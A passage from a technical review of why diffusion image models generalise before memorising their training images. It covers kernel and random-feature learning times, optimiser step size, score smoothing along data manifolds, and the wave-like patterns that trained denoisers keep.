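Doubling n slightly more than doubles the time. The excess comes from the −1 in the formula, which matters more as n approaches F, the size above which this network cannot memorise its training set. With unlimited features the times would be exactly 32, 64 and 128.

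Between the two learning times, the network has learned the components with large eigenvalues and almost none of the others. Bonnaire and colleagues show that its training and test losses are then nearly equal, and that the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(n/d). In their simulations, the smallest error in the score also fell as the training set grew, roughly as n^(−0.59), though they have no theory for that exponent. So in this model, extra data delays overfitting and also improves the best network reached before overfitting starts. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided training time by the predicted τ_mem, the loss curves for different n lined up, at noise levels from t = 0.001 to 0.1 and for data with half or twice the standard spread.

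In the theory, τ_mem is the time at which the test loss starts to rise. Bonnaire and colleagues did not generate samples from the random-feature network. In the related kernel model of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, overfitting comes well before copying, so the random-feature result is best read as explaining when the training and test losses separate.

The test loss is also an imperfect guide to when to stop training. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared stopping rules for a sampler that finishes slightly above zero noise. A rule with a higher test loss sometimes gave a distribution slightly closer to the true one than the rule that minimised the test loss at every noise level.

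### Scorelets

The random-feature calculation depends on one architecture and on high-dimensional limits. Favero and colleagues reach the same dependence on n by a more general route, for any kernel that depends only on the distance r between two inputs. They assume that for nearby inputs the kernel behaves like

κ(r) ≈ κ(0) − C r^ν

where ν describes how smooth the kernel is at short range. For inputs of equal length, ν is 1 for the tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), and 2 for random features.

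At low noise, the empirical score close to a training image xᵢ is (xᵢ − y)/σ², a field of arrows that all point inwards at xᵢ. Favero and colleagues call a small piece of such a field a scorelet. For a direction u it is

b(y) = u·(y − xᵢ) R(‖y − xᵢ‖/σ)

where R is a smooth cut-off that makes the function zero more than a few σ from xᵢ. To memorise the image, a network has to learn these pieces. Their typical eigenvalue is the ratio of two averages over noisy training images:

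1. The denominator is the average of b². Only noisy versions of xᵢ contribute, and they make up 1/n of the total, so the average is proportional to σ²/n.
2. The numerator is the average of b(y) κ(‖y − y′‖) b(y′) over pairs of noisy images. Both members of the pair must come from xᵢ, which happens in 1/n² of cases.
3. A scorelet is positive on one side of xᵢ and equally negative on the other, so the constant κ(0) cancels out of the numerator. The leading term that remains comes from C r^ν, with r about as large as σ, and it makes the numerator proportional to σ^(2+ν)/n².

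Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

λ ≈ constant × σ^ν / n, so τ_mem ≳ n / σ^ν

The factor 1/n is the bump's share of the loss. The factor σ^ν comes from the smoothness of the kernel. The two sides of a narrow bump are so close together that a training step which raises the output on one side also raises it on the other, where the target is lower. The steps that fit the two sides cancel more as the bump gets narrower.

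Favero and colleagues tested both factors on a network with one hidden layer of 8,192 ReLU units, trained on Gaussian data with d = 64. With 128 training points, the time at which training and test loss separated grew as 1/σ, as predicted for ν = 1. With σ fixed at about 0.18, it grew in proportion to n. They found similar results when they initialised the network at a scale that lets its features change during training, a case the kernel argument does not cover.

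The ratio is an average of the eigenvalues that make up a scorelet, so its inverse bounds the learning time of only the slowest component. The network could in principle learn part of the bump much earlier. The argument also assumes that the bumps do not overlap. Still, the experiments suggest the estimate is close to the real time, at least for small networks and simple data.

The two theories predict different effects of the noise level. In Bonnaire and colleagues' random-feature model, with many more features than images, the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen is about n/d at every low noise level. Favero and colleagues' formula implies that the ratio keeps growing as the noise falls. The predictions probably differ because Bonnaire and colleagues let d grow without limit at a fixed noise level, while Favero and colleagues keep d fixed and lower the noise. In both theories, the delay is proportional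 to n.

### Smooth functions come first

Neural networks generally fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias that researchers first described in supervised learning. The σ^ν factor is one example. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that spectral bias also explains why their U-Nets stay close to the population score for so long, since the slowly varying part of the empirical score is close to the population score and the rapidly varying part depends on the training images.

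For the dataset of two points at −1 and +1, the empirical denoiser is tanh(y/σ²). At σ = 0.2, it rises from −0.99 to 0.99 as y goes from −0.1 to 0.1, while the population denoiser, the best denoiser for a standard normal distribution, rises only from about −0.1 to 0.1. The empirical denoiser's slope at the midpoint is 1/σ², which is 4 at σ = 0.5 and 25 at σ = 0.2. The population denoiser's slope stays below 1. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that for one-dimensional data the empirical score becomes increasingly irregular as the noise falls. It presents this as an initial argument against full memorisation, because gradient descent favours regular functions.

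Spectral bias explains why the bumps are learned late, but explaining why the delay is proportional to n also requires the 1/n share of the loss.

### Why repeated noise matters

Diffusion training shows the network each image repeatedly with fresh noise, whereas ordinary regression gives each input one label. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of this repetition by giving each of the n training images m fixed noise draws, where m = 1 corresponds to ordinary regression. They examine the matrix of kernel values between all nm noisy images.

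For n well above d, the matrix always has a group of large eigenvalues, of size about nm/d, that reflects the overall covariance of the data. With one noise draw per image (m = 1), there is no separate group for memorising. With two or more, a second group of much smaller eigenvalues appears, of size about m, whose components follow the differences between noise draws of the same image. A component with eigenvalue λ is learned in a time of about nm/(dλ), so the large group takes a time of order 1 and the small group a time of order n/d. This matches the result for random features, though this model has no random first layer.

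In this model, Urfin and colleagues find that full training leaves a systematic error in the score that does not shrink as the number of training examples, n, grows. If training stops at the best time, this error shrinks as (d/n)².

They also tested whether the small eigenvalues are responsible for copying. For greyscale CelebA faces, they computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and generated images using only its r largest components, which imitates stopping training early. They used 256 to 3,072 faces with eight noise draws each. The FID fell at about the same r for every set size, but the r at which copies appeared was proportional to the number of training faces. With 3,072 faces, intermediate values of r gave new faces that differed from the training images in gender, hairstyle or accessories. With all 24,576 components, every output they show reproduced a training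 image. Every sampling run in the copying test started from a noise pattern used in training, which probably made copies easier to find than fresh noise would have.

A kernel cannot change during training, so they repeated the analysis on a U-Net of ordinary width, trained on 256 faces until 86% of its samples were copies. The two groups of eigenvalues were present throughout training. In another run, they added a penalty strong enough to suppress every component beyond the n-th largest. The network then produced no copies in 10,000 steps, compared with about half of the samples without the penalty, and its test loss did not get worse. This is the most direct evidence among these results that the slow components cause copying in a network that learns its own features, although it comes from one small dataset.

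For the real images, the large group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the predicted d. Urfin and colleagues attribute this to the uneven variance of photographs, which can cause the groups in their theory to merge.

### The order in which networks learn the data

The smooth part of the score has fast and slow components of its own. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, solve the case of a linear denoiser, which can learn only the mean and covariance. If the training images have variance λ₀ along some direction, the denoiser learns that direction at a rate proportional to

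e^(−2t) λ₀ + Δ

which is the variance of the noisy images along it. In photographs, the directions with the largest variance describe broad features such as background colour and shading, and those with small variance describe detail. A linear denoiser therefore learns the broad features first.

The slow directions are also the ones that overfit. When there are fewer images than dimensions, some directions have no variance in the training set. The fully trained denoiser removes everything along them as noise, even though new images do vary there. At t = 0.01, it learns a direction with no variance about 50 times more slowly than one with variance 1, so stopping early avoids most of the overfitting. In simulations with d = 1,000, the best stopping time came later with more images and when the variance was concentrated in fewer directions.

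A linear denoiser cannot copy individual images, so this result covers only the milder kind of overfitting. It also leaves out everything in an image that the covariance does not describe, such as sharp edges and recognisable objects. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, measured when a U-Net begins to use such structure. They trained it on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on real images and on random ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network denoised both equally well, so it was using nothing beyond the mean and covariance. After that it did better on the real images. The same happened with CelebA.

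Bardone and colleagues explain the order with a theory based on artificial data that have two special directions. Along one, the data are Gaussian with a larger variance than elsewhere. Along the other, the values cluster around two points but have the same variance as in an ordinary direction, so only higher-order statistics can reveal it. Their denoiser has a single unit and sees a fresh example at every step. It finds the high-variance direction after a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the dimension of the data, but needs at least about d³ to find the clustered one. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that means hundreds of examples for the first and a million for the second. When the two directions share a hidden cause, so that finding one helps to find the other, d examples are enough for both. Natural images may contain many such links, which could explain why U-Nets learn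 complicated structure from far fewer than d³ images, but Bardone and colleagues prove the effect only for their artificial data.

Urfin and colleagues compare this order with the time at which memorisation starts. Their kernel learns a linear function first, then quadratic terms, then cubic ones. Learning terms of degree k takes about d^k images and a training time of about d^(k−1), and memorisation starts at n/d. For d = 100 and n = 500,000, again leaving constants aside, the kernel learns the linear function at time 1 and the quadratic terms at time 100. Memorisation starts at time 5,000, before the cubic terms, which would come at time 10,000.

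| What the kernel learns | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Linear terms | 1 |
| Quadratic terms | 100 |
| Cubic terms | never, as they need about 1,000,000 images |
| Details of individual images | 5,000 |

The model learns terms of every degree that the data can support before it memorises. With more data, it can learn terms of higher degree, and memorisation happens later. Similarly, in the artificial grammar of Favero and colleagues, deeper rules became learnable as n grew. Urfin and colleagues add that when n is limited to a fixed power of d, a kernel of this kind can only partly memorise its training set, because the exact empirical score contains terms of every degree.

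### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations assume that the kernel does not change during training, which is a serious limitation for image generation. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images number only about d^1.35, too few for a lazy network without built-in knowledge of images to learn much more than a Gaussian approximation of them. Yet U-Nets trained on the same data generate recognisable animals and vehicles. The theories therefore explain why copying starts late much better than they explain why the samples are good before then.

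The random-feature formula also does not capture the effect of width. When F is much larger than n, τ_mem hardly depends on F, whereas in the face experiments both times fell in inverse proportion to the width of the U-Nets. This may be partly because the random-feature model divides its output by √F, which cancels the growth of the kernel with width. Without that factor, the kernel would grow with width, which would speed up every component equally and leave the ratio of the two times unchanged. That would agree with the U-Net measurements, but none of these studies tests it.

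The exact results mostly assume data that behave like a Gaussian in high dimensions, but photographs have clusters, edges and objects. Work on more structured data is under way. According to *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026), George and Macris have extended the random-feature results to data on a manifold (a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it). *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) simulates random-feature training on groups of unequal size.

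The formulas describe plain gradient descent, and no exact theory covers Adam. In simulations of the random-feature model and the one-layer ReLU network, Adam changed the constant in τ_mem, but τ_mem stayed proportional to n.

Each calculation uses a separate network for every noise level. A real model uses the same parameters at all noise levels, so what it learns at high noise also changes its output at low noise. The U-Nets in the face experiments shared parameters in this way, and their copying time was still proportional to n. The calculations therefore predict how copying time depends on n in real networks, but not the constant of proportionality.

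## Do the optimiser and the loss also hold back copying?

The calculations of learning speed assume gradient descent with very small steps, which would eventually bring a large enough network to the empirical score. Real optimisers take larger steps, and some minima are too narrow for them to settle in. The denoising loss may also limit copying, because a network that fits it imperfectly tends to spread its samples along the data instead of away from it.

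### Steps too large for a narrow minimum

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight c through ½λ(c − c*)², where λ is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but ends up half as far away. With λ = 30, the factor is −2 and the distance doubles at every step. Training can therefore settle only where

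λ ≤ 2/η

For a network with many parameters, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the random-feature model the Hessian is the same everywhere, so this limit cannot exclude one solution and allow another. *Taking a Big Step*, by Wu, Marion, Biau and Boyer, studies a network whose Hessian varies. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained on one-dimensional data. Its output is a chain of straight segments, where each unit adds one bend and the unit's output weight sets how sharp that bend is. Shifting a sharp bend sideways changes the output more than shifting a gentle one, so functions with sharp bends lie at sharper minima, where λ is larger.

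They measure the total bending of a score function s by

∫ |s″(y)| π(y) dy

where the weight π emphasises the middle of the training data. At a stable minimum with a very low loss, the total bending is at most about 1/(2η). The empirical score bends far more than that at low noise. For the two training points at −1 and +1, its slope rises from −4 near the training points to 12 at the midpoint when σ = 0.5, then falls back, a total change of 32 if π is left out. At σ = 0.2 the total is 1,250. The population score for a standard normal distribution is a straight line and does not bend at all.

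Their main theorem says that a network at a stable minimum cannot come arbitrarily close to the empirical score if σ is small enough and, roughly,

η > 4,096 σ² / (n²Δ)

where Δ is the smallest gap between two training points. The proof also works for gradient descent without random batches, so the barrier comes from the length of the steps and not from noise in the gradient. For points scattered uniformly over an interval, Δ shrinks as 1/n², so n roughly cancels out of the threshold. The theorem therefore does not explain why copying starts later with more data. The random-feature calculation produces that delay even with vanishingly small steps.

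In their experiments on one-dimensional and ten-dimensional data, larger steps left the network further from the empirical score. They also trained a small diffusion model on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. A step size of 0.05 gave samples close to the training points, while a step size of 2 gave samples spread like the true distribution. The samples from large steps resembled draws from a Gaussian fitted to the training points, because large steps restricted the network to a linear score. A linear score is correct for Gaussian data but would give only a blurred approximation of photographs, so large steps can prevent copying without giving good samples.

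### What changes when real networks train

The theorem describes where training can end, but developers usually stop much earlier. Marion and Wu tested how step size and other settings affect models during training, using U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam. They took copying to start at τ_mem, when the training and test losses diverge. They measured fidelity with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the Inception features of two sets of images onto random directions and calculates how far apart the projected values are. For each model, they recorded the lowest distance reached before τ_mem.

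| Change | Range | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | later, in proportion to n | better |
| Larger network | 3 to 201 million parameters | sooner | better |
| Larger batches | 16 to 128 | sooner, in inverse proportion to batch size | worse |
| Larger steps | η from 0.00001 to 0.0004 | later than a proportional speed-up would give | better |

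More images and more parameters move the start of copying in opposite directions, yet both improve fidelity, so a single ratio of parameters to images cannot describe their effects on both copying and fidelity. Once copying had begun, the share of copies rose more slowly with larger training sets, while batch size hardly affected that rate.

The step-size result agrees only partly with the theorem. The largest step size, close to the value at which training breaks down, delayed copying relative to the amount of training but did not prevent it. Adam rescales its steps, so the 2/η limit for plain gradient descent does not apply to it directly. Larger steps also improved fidelity well before training reached any minimum, a stage that a theory of minima does not cover. Small batches had a similar effect. Marion and Wu call for a theory of how these settings shape the network partway through training.

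They found that the distance between generated and real images, measured by both the sliced Wasserstein distance and the FID, fell, rose and fell again. They had expected it to fall until copying began and then rise. The distance to both training and test images rose, so this was not ordinary overfitting. They checked whether the network was learning some noise levels before others, but found no pattern that explained the rise. They did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

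Marion and Wu point out the same shape in Bonnaire and colleagues' face experiments, especially with 1,024 images. This may be why that model had a worse FID after 190,000 steps than much later, when it was copying. One possible cause is a phase between overfitting and copying in which samples are poor, as in the kernel model of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues. Copying would then bring the samples close to real images again. Whether U-Nets go through such a phase is unknown.

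Marion and Wu conclude that why large diffusion models do not memorise is "largely resolved", because developers stop training before copying starts. They argue that researchers should now study what a model learns before that point. Their explanation is a fair reading of the evidence for typical samples and fixed training recipes. It is less convincing as a quantitative account, because nobody can yet predict the constant of proportionality, and it is unclear whether to count steps or passes over the data.

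### Steps or passes over the data?

In Marion and Wu's runs, τ_mem was proportional to n/B, where B is the batch size, so the number of passes over the data before copying did not depend on n. Bonnaire and colleagues' full-batch runs on faces contradict this, because the number of passes before copying grew with n.

One group dated the start of copying by the split in the losses and the other by the first copies, but this probably does not explain the conflict. Bonnaire and colleagues found that both events were delayed in proportion to n in their ordinary runs. The difference in method would matter only if the gap between the two events depended strongly on batch size.

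The optimiser could explain part of the effect of batch size. With plain gradient descent at a fixed step size, a larger batch makes each step less random but leaves the average step unchanged, so it should barely change the number of steps before copying. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When random differences between batches dominate the gradient, its size falls as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so the useful part of each step grows as √B. Going from batches of 16 to 128 would therefore bring copying forward by a factor of about 2.8, but Marion and Wu's results fit a factor of 8. Adam also does not keep the number of passes before copying constant in full-batch training. When Bonnaire and colleagues used it with B = n on artificial data from two Gaussians, τ_mem still grew in proportion to n from 256 to 4,096 points.

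The other possible explanation for the conflict is the range of batch sizes. If larger batches stop speeding up copying beyond some size, that size would have to be about 128 to fit both sets of results, exactly where one group's range ends and the other's begins. That size could differ between networks and optimisers, which would make the coincidence less suspicious. Adam and the range of batch sizes could together explain the conflict, but testing this would require varying B from 16 up to n on one training set with both optimisers.

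Whether copying depends on the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data matters to developers who increase the batch size along with the dataset. With batches of 512, the grey-face models began to copy after about 300 steps per training image. With batches of 4,096, they would still begin after about 300 steps per image if copying depends on steps, but after only about 38 if it depends on passes.

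### Smoothing that follows the data

A network that does not fully fit the empirical score has usually learned a smoother version of it, as spectral bias would suggest. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, study how that smoothing affects the samples by replacing the trained network with the empirical score averaged over nearby points. Because the score is the gradient of the log density, averaging the score amounts to averaging the log density. Older methods average the density itself, which has a very different effect.

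Suppose that all the training images lie on a straight line in a plane. Let u be the position along the line and z the distance from it. The log density of the noisy training images is

f(u) − z²/(2σ²) + constant

where f has a peak at each training image. Now average this over random shifts of typical size ρ in both directions. The peaks of f spread out and fill the gaps between the images. The average of z² becomes z² + ρ², which changes the second term only by a constant, and a constant does not affect the score. Samples therefore spread along the line but stay as close to it as before. Averaging the density would also thicken the line, from σ to √(σ² + ρ²). With σ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, it would become ten times as thick.

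Real data are more likely to lie near a curved surface, or manifold. Farghly and colleagues prove that smoothing the score still acts mostly along the surface if the smoothing is narrow compared with the surface's radius of curvature. The guarantee is weak for images because its error bound grows roughly as m√(d − m) ρ divided by the surface's reach, where ρ is the smoothing width. The reach is the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface (for a circle, its radius). With d = 3,072 and m = 100 independent directions of variation, the bound is small only if ρ is much smaller than about 1/5,500 of the reach.

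Their experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond what the theorem guarantees. They encoded handwritten digits as lists of 32 numbers and used 100 images of the digit 4 as training data. With little smoothing, the sampler returned training images. With more smoothing, it produced new images that still looked like 4s, whereas averaging the density instead soon produced poor images. Too much smoothing can lose the shape of the data. When the training points lay on a wavy circle, a little smoothing kept the waves, more produced a plain circle, and even more collapsed every sample to the centre.

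The wavy circle also shows that a finite dataset can fit more than one surface. The kind and amount of smoothing determine how the model fills the gaps between data points. Farghly and colleagues choose the smoothing by hand, so they explain why a smoothed score gives realistic new samples, but not how strongly a trained U-Net smooths or in which directions.

### The surface before the density

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, give a reason why a rough score can be good enough for realistic images. They assume that clean data lie exactly on a smooth surface. At low noise, the log density of a noisy image y near the surface is approximately

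−dist(y)²/(2σ²) + log p(y*) + a curvature term + a constant

where dist(y) is the distance from y to the surface, y* is the nearest point on it, and p is the density of clean data along the surface. Only the distance term is divided by σ². At σ = 0.01, an image that is 0.05 away from the surface has a log density 12.5 lower than one on it. Being in a region where data are twice as common raises the log density by only 0.69. At σ = 0.001, the distance term is a hundred times larger and the density term is unchanged.

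A model can therefore make large errors in the score and still keep its samples on the surface. Li and colleagues prove that the samples stay there if the error is much smaller than 1/σ², whereas recovering the density requires an error that shrinks to zero as the noise does. With an error in between, the samples look realistic but could follow almost any distribution along the surface. For example, a face generator might produce only believable faces but get the mix of ages wrong.

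This result uses the true density, as if the training set were infinite. A finite training set of n separate points can also be treated as a surface, and its empirical score pulls samples towards those points just as strongly. The difference in scale therefore cannot by itself explain why a network would learn the smooth surface before the separate points.

Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, address finite training sets and divide sampling into two stages. They assume that at high noise the network closely fits the noisy training set, which is harmless because heavy noise makes the training set and the true distribution nearly indistinguishable. They assume that at low noise the network has learned only a coarse score, and they prove that this score moves each sample to approximately the nearest point on the surface.

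A circle of radius 1 with a training point at (1, 0) illustrates why this produces new images. If noise moves the training point to (1.1, 0.3), the nearest point on the circle is about 15 degrees away from (1, 0), so the sampler ends at a new point that still lies on the circle. If no other training point is close, the empirical score would instead take the sample back to (1, 0).

Shen and colleagues measure how finely the samples cover the surface. For data with m independent directions of variation, the training set alone leaves gaps of about n^(−1/m). Diffusion sampling with a coarse score covers the surface down to a scale of about n^(−β/4m), where β measures the surface's smoothness, and this is finer when β is above 4. For a million images with m = 10 and β = 8, the two scales are about 0.25 and 0.06 respectively, ignoring constants.

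In the paper's experiments, samples quickly got closer to the surface during training, while copying stayed rare until later. The proof assumes that the network has a coarse score of the right kind and that the surface is smooth enough to have a large β, which nobody has measured for photographs. Under these assumptions, a model can generate new, realistic data without learning the full distribution. The proof doesn't follow the training process, so it doesn't show that gradient descent produces such a model.

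### Do random targets matter?

The denoising loss trains the network on a random target, (x − y)/σ², where x is the training image that produced the noisy image y. This target equals the empirical score only on average. For the two points at −1 and +1 with σ = 0.5, the target at the midpoint is −4 half the time and +4 the other half, while the empirical score there is 0. Close to either training point, the target hardly varies.

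*Generalization through variance* (Vastola, 2025) argues that this randomness is a major reason why diffusion models generalise. A network trained on a finite number of noisy images makes random errors, which are largest between training examples, where the targets vary most. Vastola shows that, averaged over training runs, sampling with such a network behaves like exact sampling with extra noise in those places, which can move samples into the gaps between training examples. For a linear model with many features, the strength of this noise is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of noisy images used in training. That ratio need not be small in practice. The CIFAR-10 network of Karras and colleagues had about 56 million parameters and trained on 200 million noisy images, or 0.28 parameters per noisy image.

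The theory covers linear models and very wide networks, with illustrations in one and two dimensions. Filling the gaps between training points does not always help. With training points at −1, 0 and 1, the settings that changed the distribution most did not clearly give the best distribution. In the simplest version of the model, the extra noise can drive samples out of the gaps more quickly.

Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, argue that the targets are hardly random for real images. They study flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the straight-line direction from noise to image. For CIFAR-10, the random target was already almost identical to its average when σ was about 4, long before the image was clear. This happens because of the collapse that Biroli and colleagues describe, in which one training image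 gets nearly all the weight in the average.

They also looked for the stage of sampling that makes images new. They began each sample with the exact minimiser of the loss and switched to a trained network partway through. Switching at σ ≈ 4 gave images as new as those the network made on its own. Switching at σ ≈ 1.5 was too late, because the sample was already heading to almost the same image the exact minimiser would have given. So in these models, novelty depends on errors the network makes at fairly high noise, while the low-noise calculations of learning speed describe a later stage of sampling.

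In their most direct test, Bertrand and colleagues made the targets less random by averaging them over 128, 256 or 1,000 training images, weighted by how probable each one was. This does not change the minimiser of the loss. The FID stayed the same or improved slightly on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

This is good evidence that large image models can produce good samples without random targets. It is weaker evidence about copying, because FID does not detect copies and standard training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produces hardly any. Repeating the test on a few thousand images and recording when copies appear would show whether random targets delay memorisation.

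The noise added to each image is a separate source of randomness. George and colleagues found that the number of noisy versions of each image has a significant but complicated effect on memorisation, both in experiments and in their random-feature theory. One reason, from Urfin and colleagues' kernel model, is that the slow components responsible for copying appear only when each image has at least two noise draws. Normal training draws fresh noise at every step, so each image gets more draws with every pass through the data. Karras and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model on each image about 4,000 times, so a shortage of noise draws is unlikely to have kept it from copying. A shortage could matter more for models trained on each image only a few times.

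## Do denoisers have a built-in preference for certain image patterns?

Farghly and colleagues' theory does not specify the directions in which a trained network smooths, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues' study of trained denoisers is useful here. They found that the networks preserve wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in each image and remove most of the rest, and they argue that convolutional networks favour such patterns whatever the data. This preference could explain why a network that has not memorised its training images still makes useful errors, since the patterns happen to suit photographs.

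### Which parts of an image a denoiser keeps

The analysis uses the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Each eigenvector of this table has as many values as the image, so it is itself an image. Adding a small amount of an eigenvector to the noisy image adds λ times that amount to the output, where λ is its eigenvalue. A pattern passes through the denoiser almost unchanged if its λ is near 1 and is mostly removed if its λ is near 0.

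Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed all additive constants from their networks, which makes the same description hold for the whole output:

x̂(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

Here ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of pattern eₖ in the noisy image y. The denoiser splits the image into patterns, shrinks each one by its own factor and adds the results. The linear denoiser that Wang and colleagues studied uses the same set of patterns for every image. In a neural network, both the patterns and the factors change with y.

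For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ², so the denoiser keeps the patterns along which the clean image could still vary. For a single pixel drawn from a standard normal distribution, with σ = 0.5, the remaining variance is 0.2, so the denoiser's slope is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Its squared error is σ² times the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, averaged over noisy images, so good denoising means keeping few patterns.

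How much of a pattern to keep depends on its size in the clean image. If the clean image has a component of size a along a pattern, and the denoiser keeps a share λ of the noisy component, the expected squared error is

(1 − λ)² a² + λ² σ²

The first term is lost signal and the second is noise that got through. Their sum is smallest at

λ = a² / (a² + σ²)

The table gives this share for three components at σ = 0.1.

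| Component a | Share kept λ | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.0096 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

The error depends heavily on the choice of patterns. For an image whose squared components add up to 1, the total error is 0.038 if four patterns carry all of it, with a = 0.5 each. If the same image is spread evenly over 100 patterns, with a = 0.1 each, the error is 0.5, thirteen times as large.

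The formula uses the clean image, which a real denoiser doesn't have. If the set of patterns is fixed, a simple rule that compares each noisy component with the noise level does almost as well. Choosing the patterns is harder, because the ideal pattern would be the clean image, which no denoiser can pick out from the noisy one. Choosing patterns from a limited set is more reliable because noise is less likely to cause a wrong choice, but the set has to suit the images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose that the network supplies such a set.

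### Waves along contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on 100,000 faces of 80 by 80 pixels, added noise of σ = 0.15 to a new face, and computed the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so the network kept few patterns. Those patterns rippled along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas, with finer ripples at smaller eigenvalues. The researchers call such a set a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, "harmonic" because the patterns are waves and "geometry-adaptive" because the waves follow the shapes in the picture.

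A preference for a limited set of solutions would also help to explain why two networks with separate training sets come to generate nearly the same face, because the particular training images would have less influence on what each network learns. In a preliminary test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues varied the resolution from 20 to 160 pixels on a side and enlarged the network to match. Larger pictures needed more training images before the training and test errors converged, but going from 80 to 160 pixels required far fewer additional images than going from 40 to 80.

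The preference for wave-like patterns does not prevent copying, since the same U-Net copies its training images when the training set is small. It might explain the quality of the function a network learns when it has too many images to memorise, or too little time.

We cannot tell from photographs whether the waves come from the network. Faces consist of smooth areas and outlines, so a network with no built-in preference might learn the same patterns from the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore used artificial images for which they knew the best denoiser, at least approximately.

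### Tests with a known best answer

The images that should suit the waves have two smoothly shaded regions with a smooth boundary between them. A number α sets how smooth they are. Mathematicians had already shown that the best patterns for such images are a kind of geometry-adaptive wave called a bandlet. Ranked by size, the squared components fall off as k^(−(α+1)), which determines how the error shrinks with the noise:

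1. Components stand out from the noise up to rank M, where M^(−(α+1)) = σ², so M = σ^(−2/(α+1)).
2. Each one kept costs an error of about σ², and the discarded ones add a similar total.
3. The error is therefore about Mσ² = (σ²)^(α/(α+1)).

On a logarithmic plot of error against noise variance, this is a line with slope α/(α+1).

| Smoothness α | Best slope | Fall in error when the noise variance falls tenfold |
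|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.6 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 6.3 times |

Networks trained on 100,000 such images came close to the best slope at each smoothness tested, and their eigenvectors were waves within the regions and along the boundary. A smaller convolutional network, with 21 layers and the same resolution throughout, gave the same result. However, the slope ignores constant factors, so a network with twice the best error at every noise level would have the same slope as one with the best error.

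The next images each showed a disk on a plain background and varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps the five patterns that correspond to these changes and removes everything else, which leaves an error of 5σ² and a slope of 1. The U-Net learned close approximations of those five patterns, but it also kept waves along the edge of the disk and across the background that it should have removed.

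Each unnecessary pattern that the denoiser keeps adds noise to its output. The clean image has no component along that pattern, so keeping a share λ of the noisy image's component adds λ²σ² to the error. Five extra patterns at λ = 0.5 would raise the total error from 5σ² to 6.25σ². A fixed number of extra patterns would leave the slope at 1, but the U-Net kept more patterns as the noise fell, and its slope was below 1.

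Two simpler cases gave similar results with the 21-layer network. One training set contained a single face at varying brightness, so the best denoiser keeps only the face. The other contained sine waves of one frequency with varying phase and brightness, so the best denoiser keeps only two patterns. In both cases the network kept these patterns but also kept additional waves.

For the last test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every image. This leaves the best possible error unchanged, because a denoiser could unscramble the picture, clean it and scramble it again. But the U-Net did much worse on the scrambled faces than on ordinary ones, with a higher error and a lower slope.

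These failures are better evidence for a built-in preference than the success is. A network with no preference could match the best slope by learning from 100,000 examples. But data alone cannot explain the waves in the disk test, since no disk image contains them and keeping them raises the training loss. The single face is the clearest case, because the network added waves even though it had only one pattern to learn.

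Some of the shortfall may have other causes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, and the extra waves might have faded with longer training. That would still be an inductive bias, but one that affects learning speed, like the late learning of sharp bumps. Their loss also gave little weight to low noise levels, which they say is why the network's performance levelled off there in the single-face test. The test with scrambled faces shows that the U-Net relies on neighbouring pixels belonging together. Any convolutional network would do this whatever patterns it favoured, so the result reflects something broader than a preference for waves. When the researchers put the eigenvectors' pixels back in order, they still saw waves that followed the face, though these were noisier, so the network had learned part of the structure without help from its design.

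### Is the preference in the network or in the data?

Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not define the class of geometry-adaptive harmonic bases mathematically. They suggest that the waves come from convolutions, whose eigenvectors are sine waves, and that the adaptation to shapes comes from how convolutions interact with ReLU units. Without a definition, nobody can list the images that a U-Net should find difficult or calculate how many examples it needs. Researchers also have to judge partly by eye whether an eigenvector belongs to the class.

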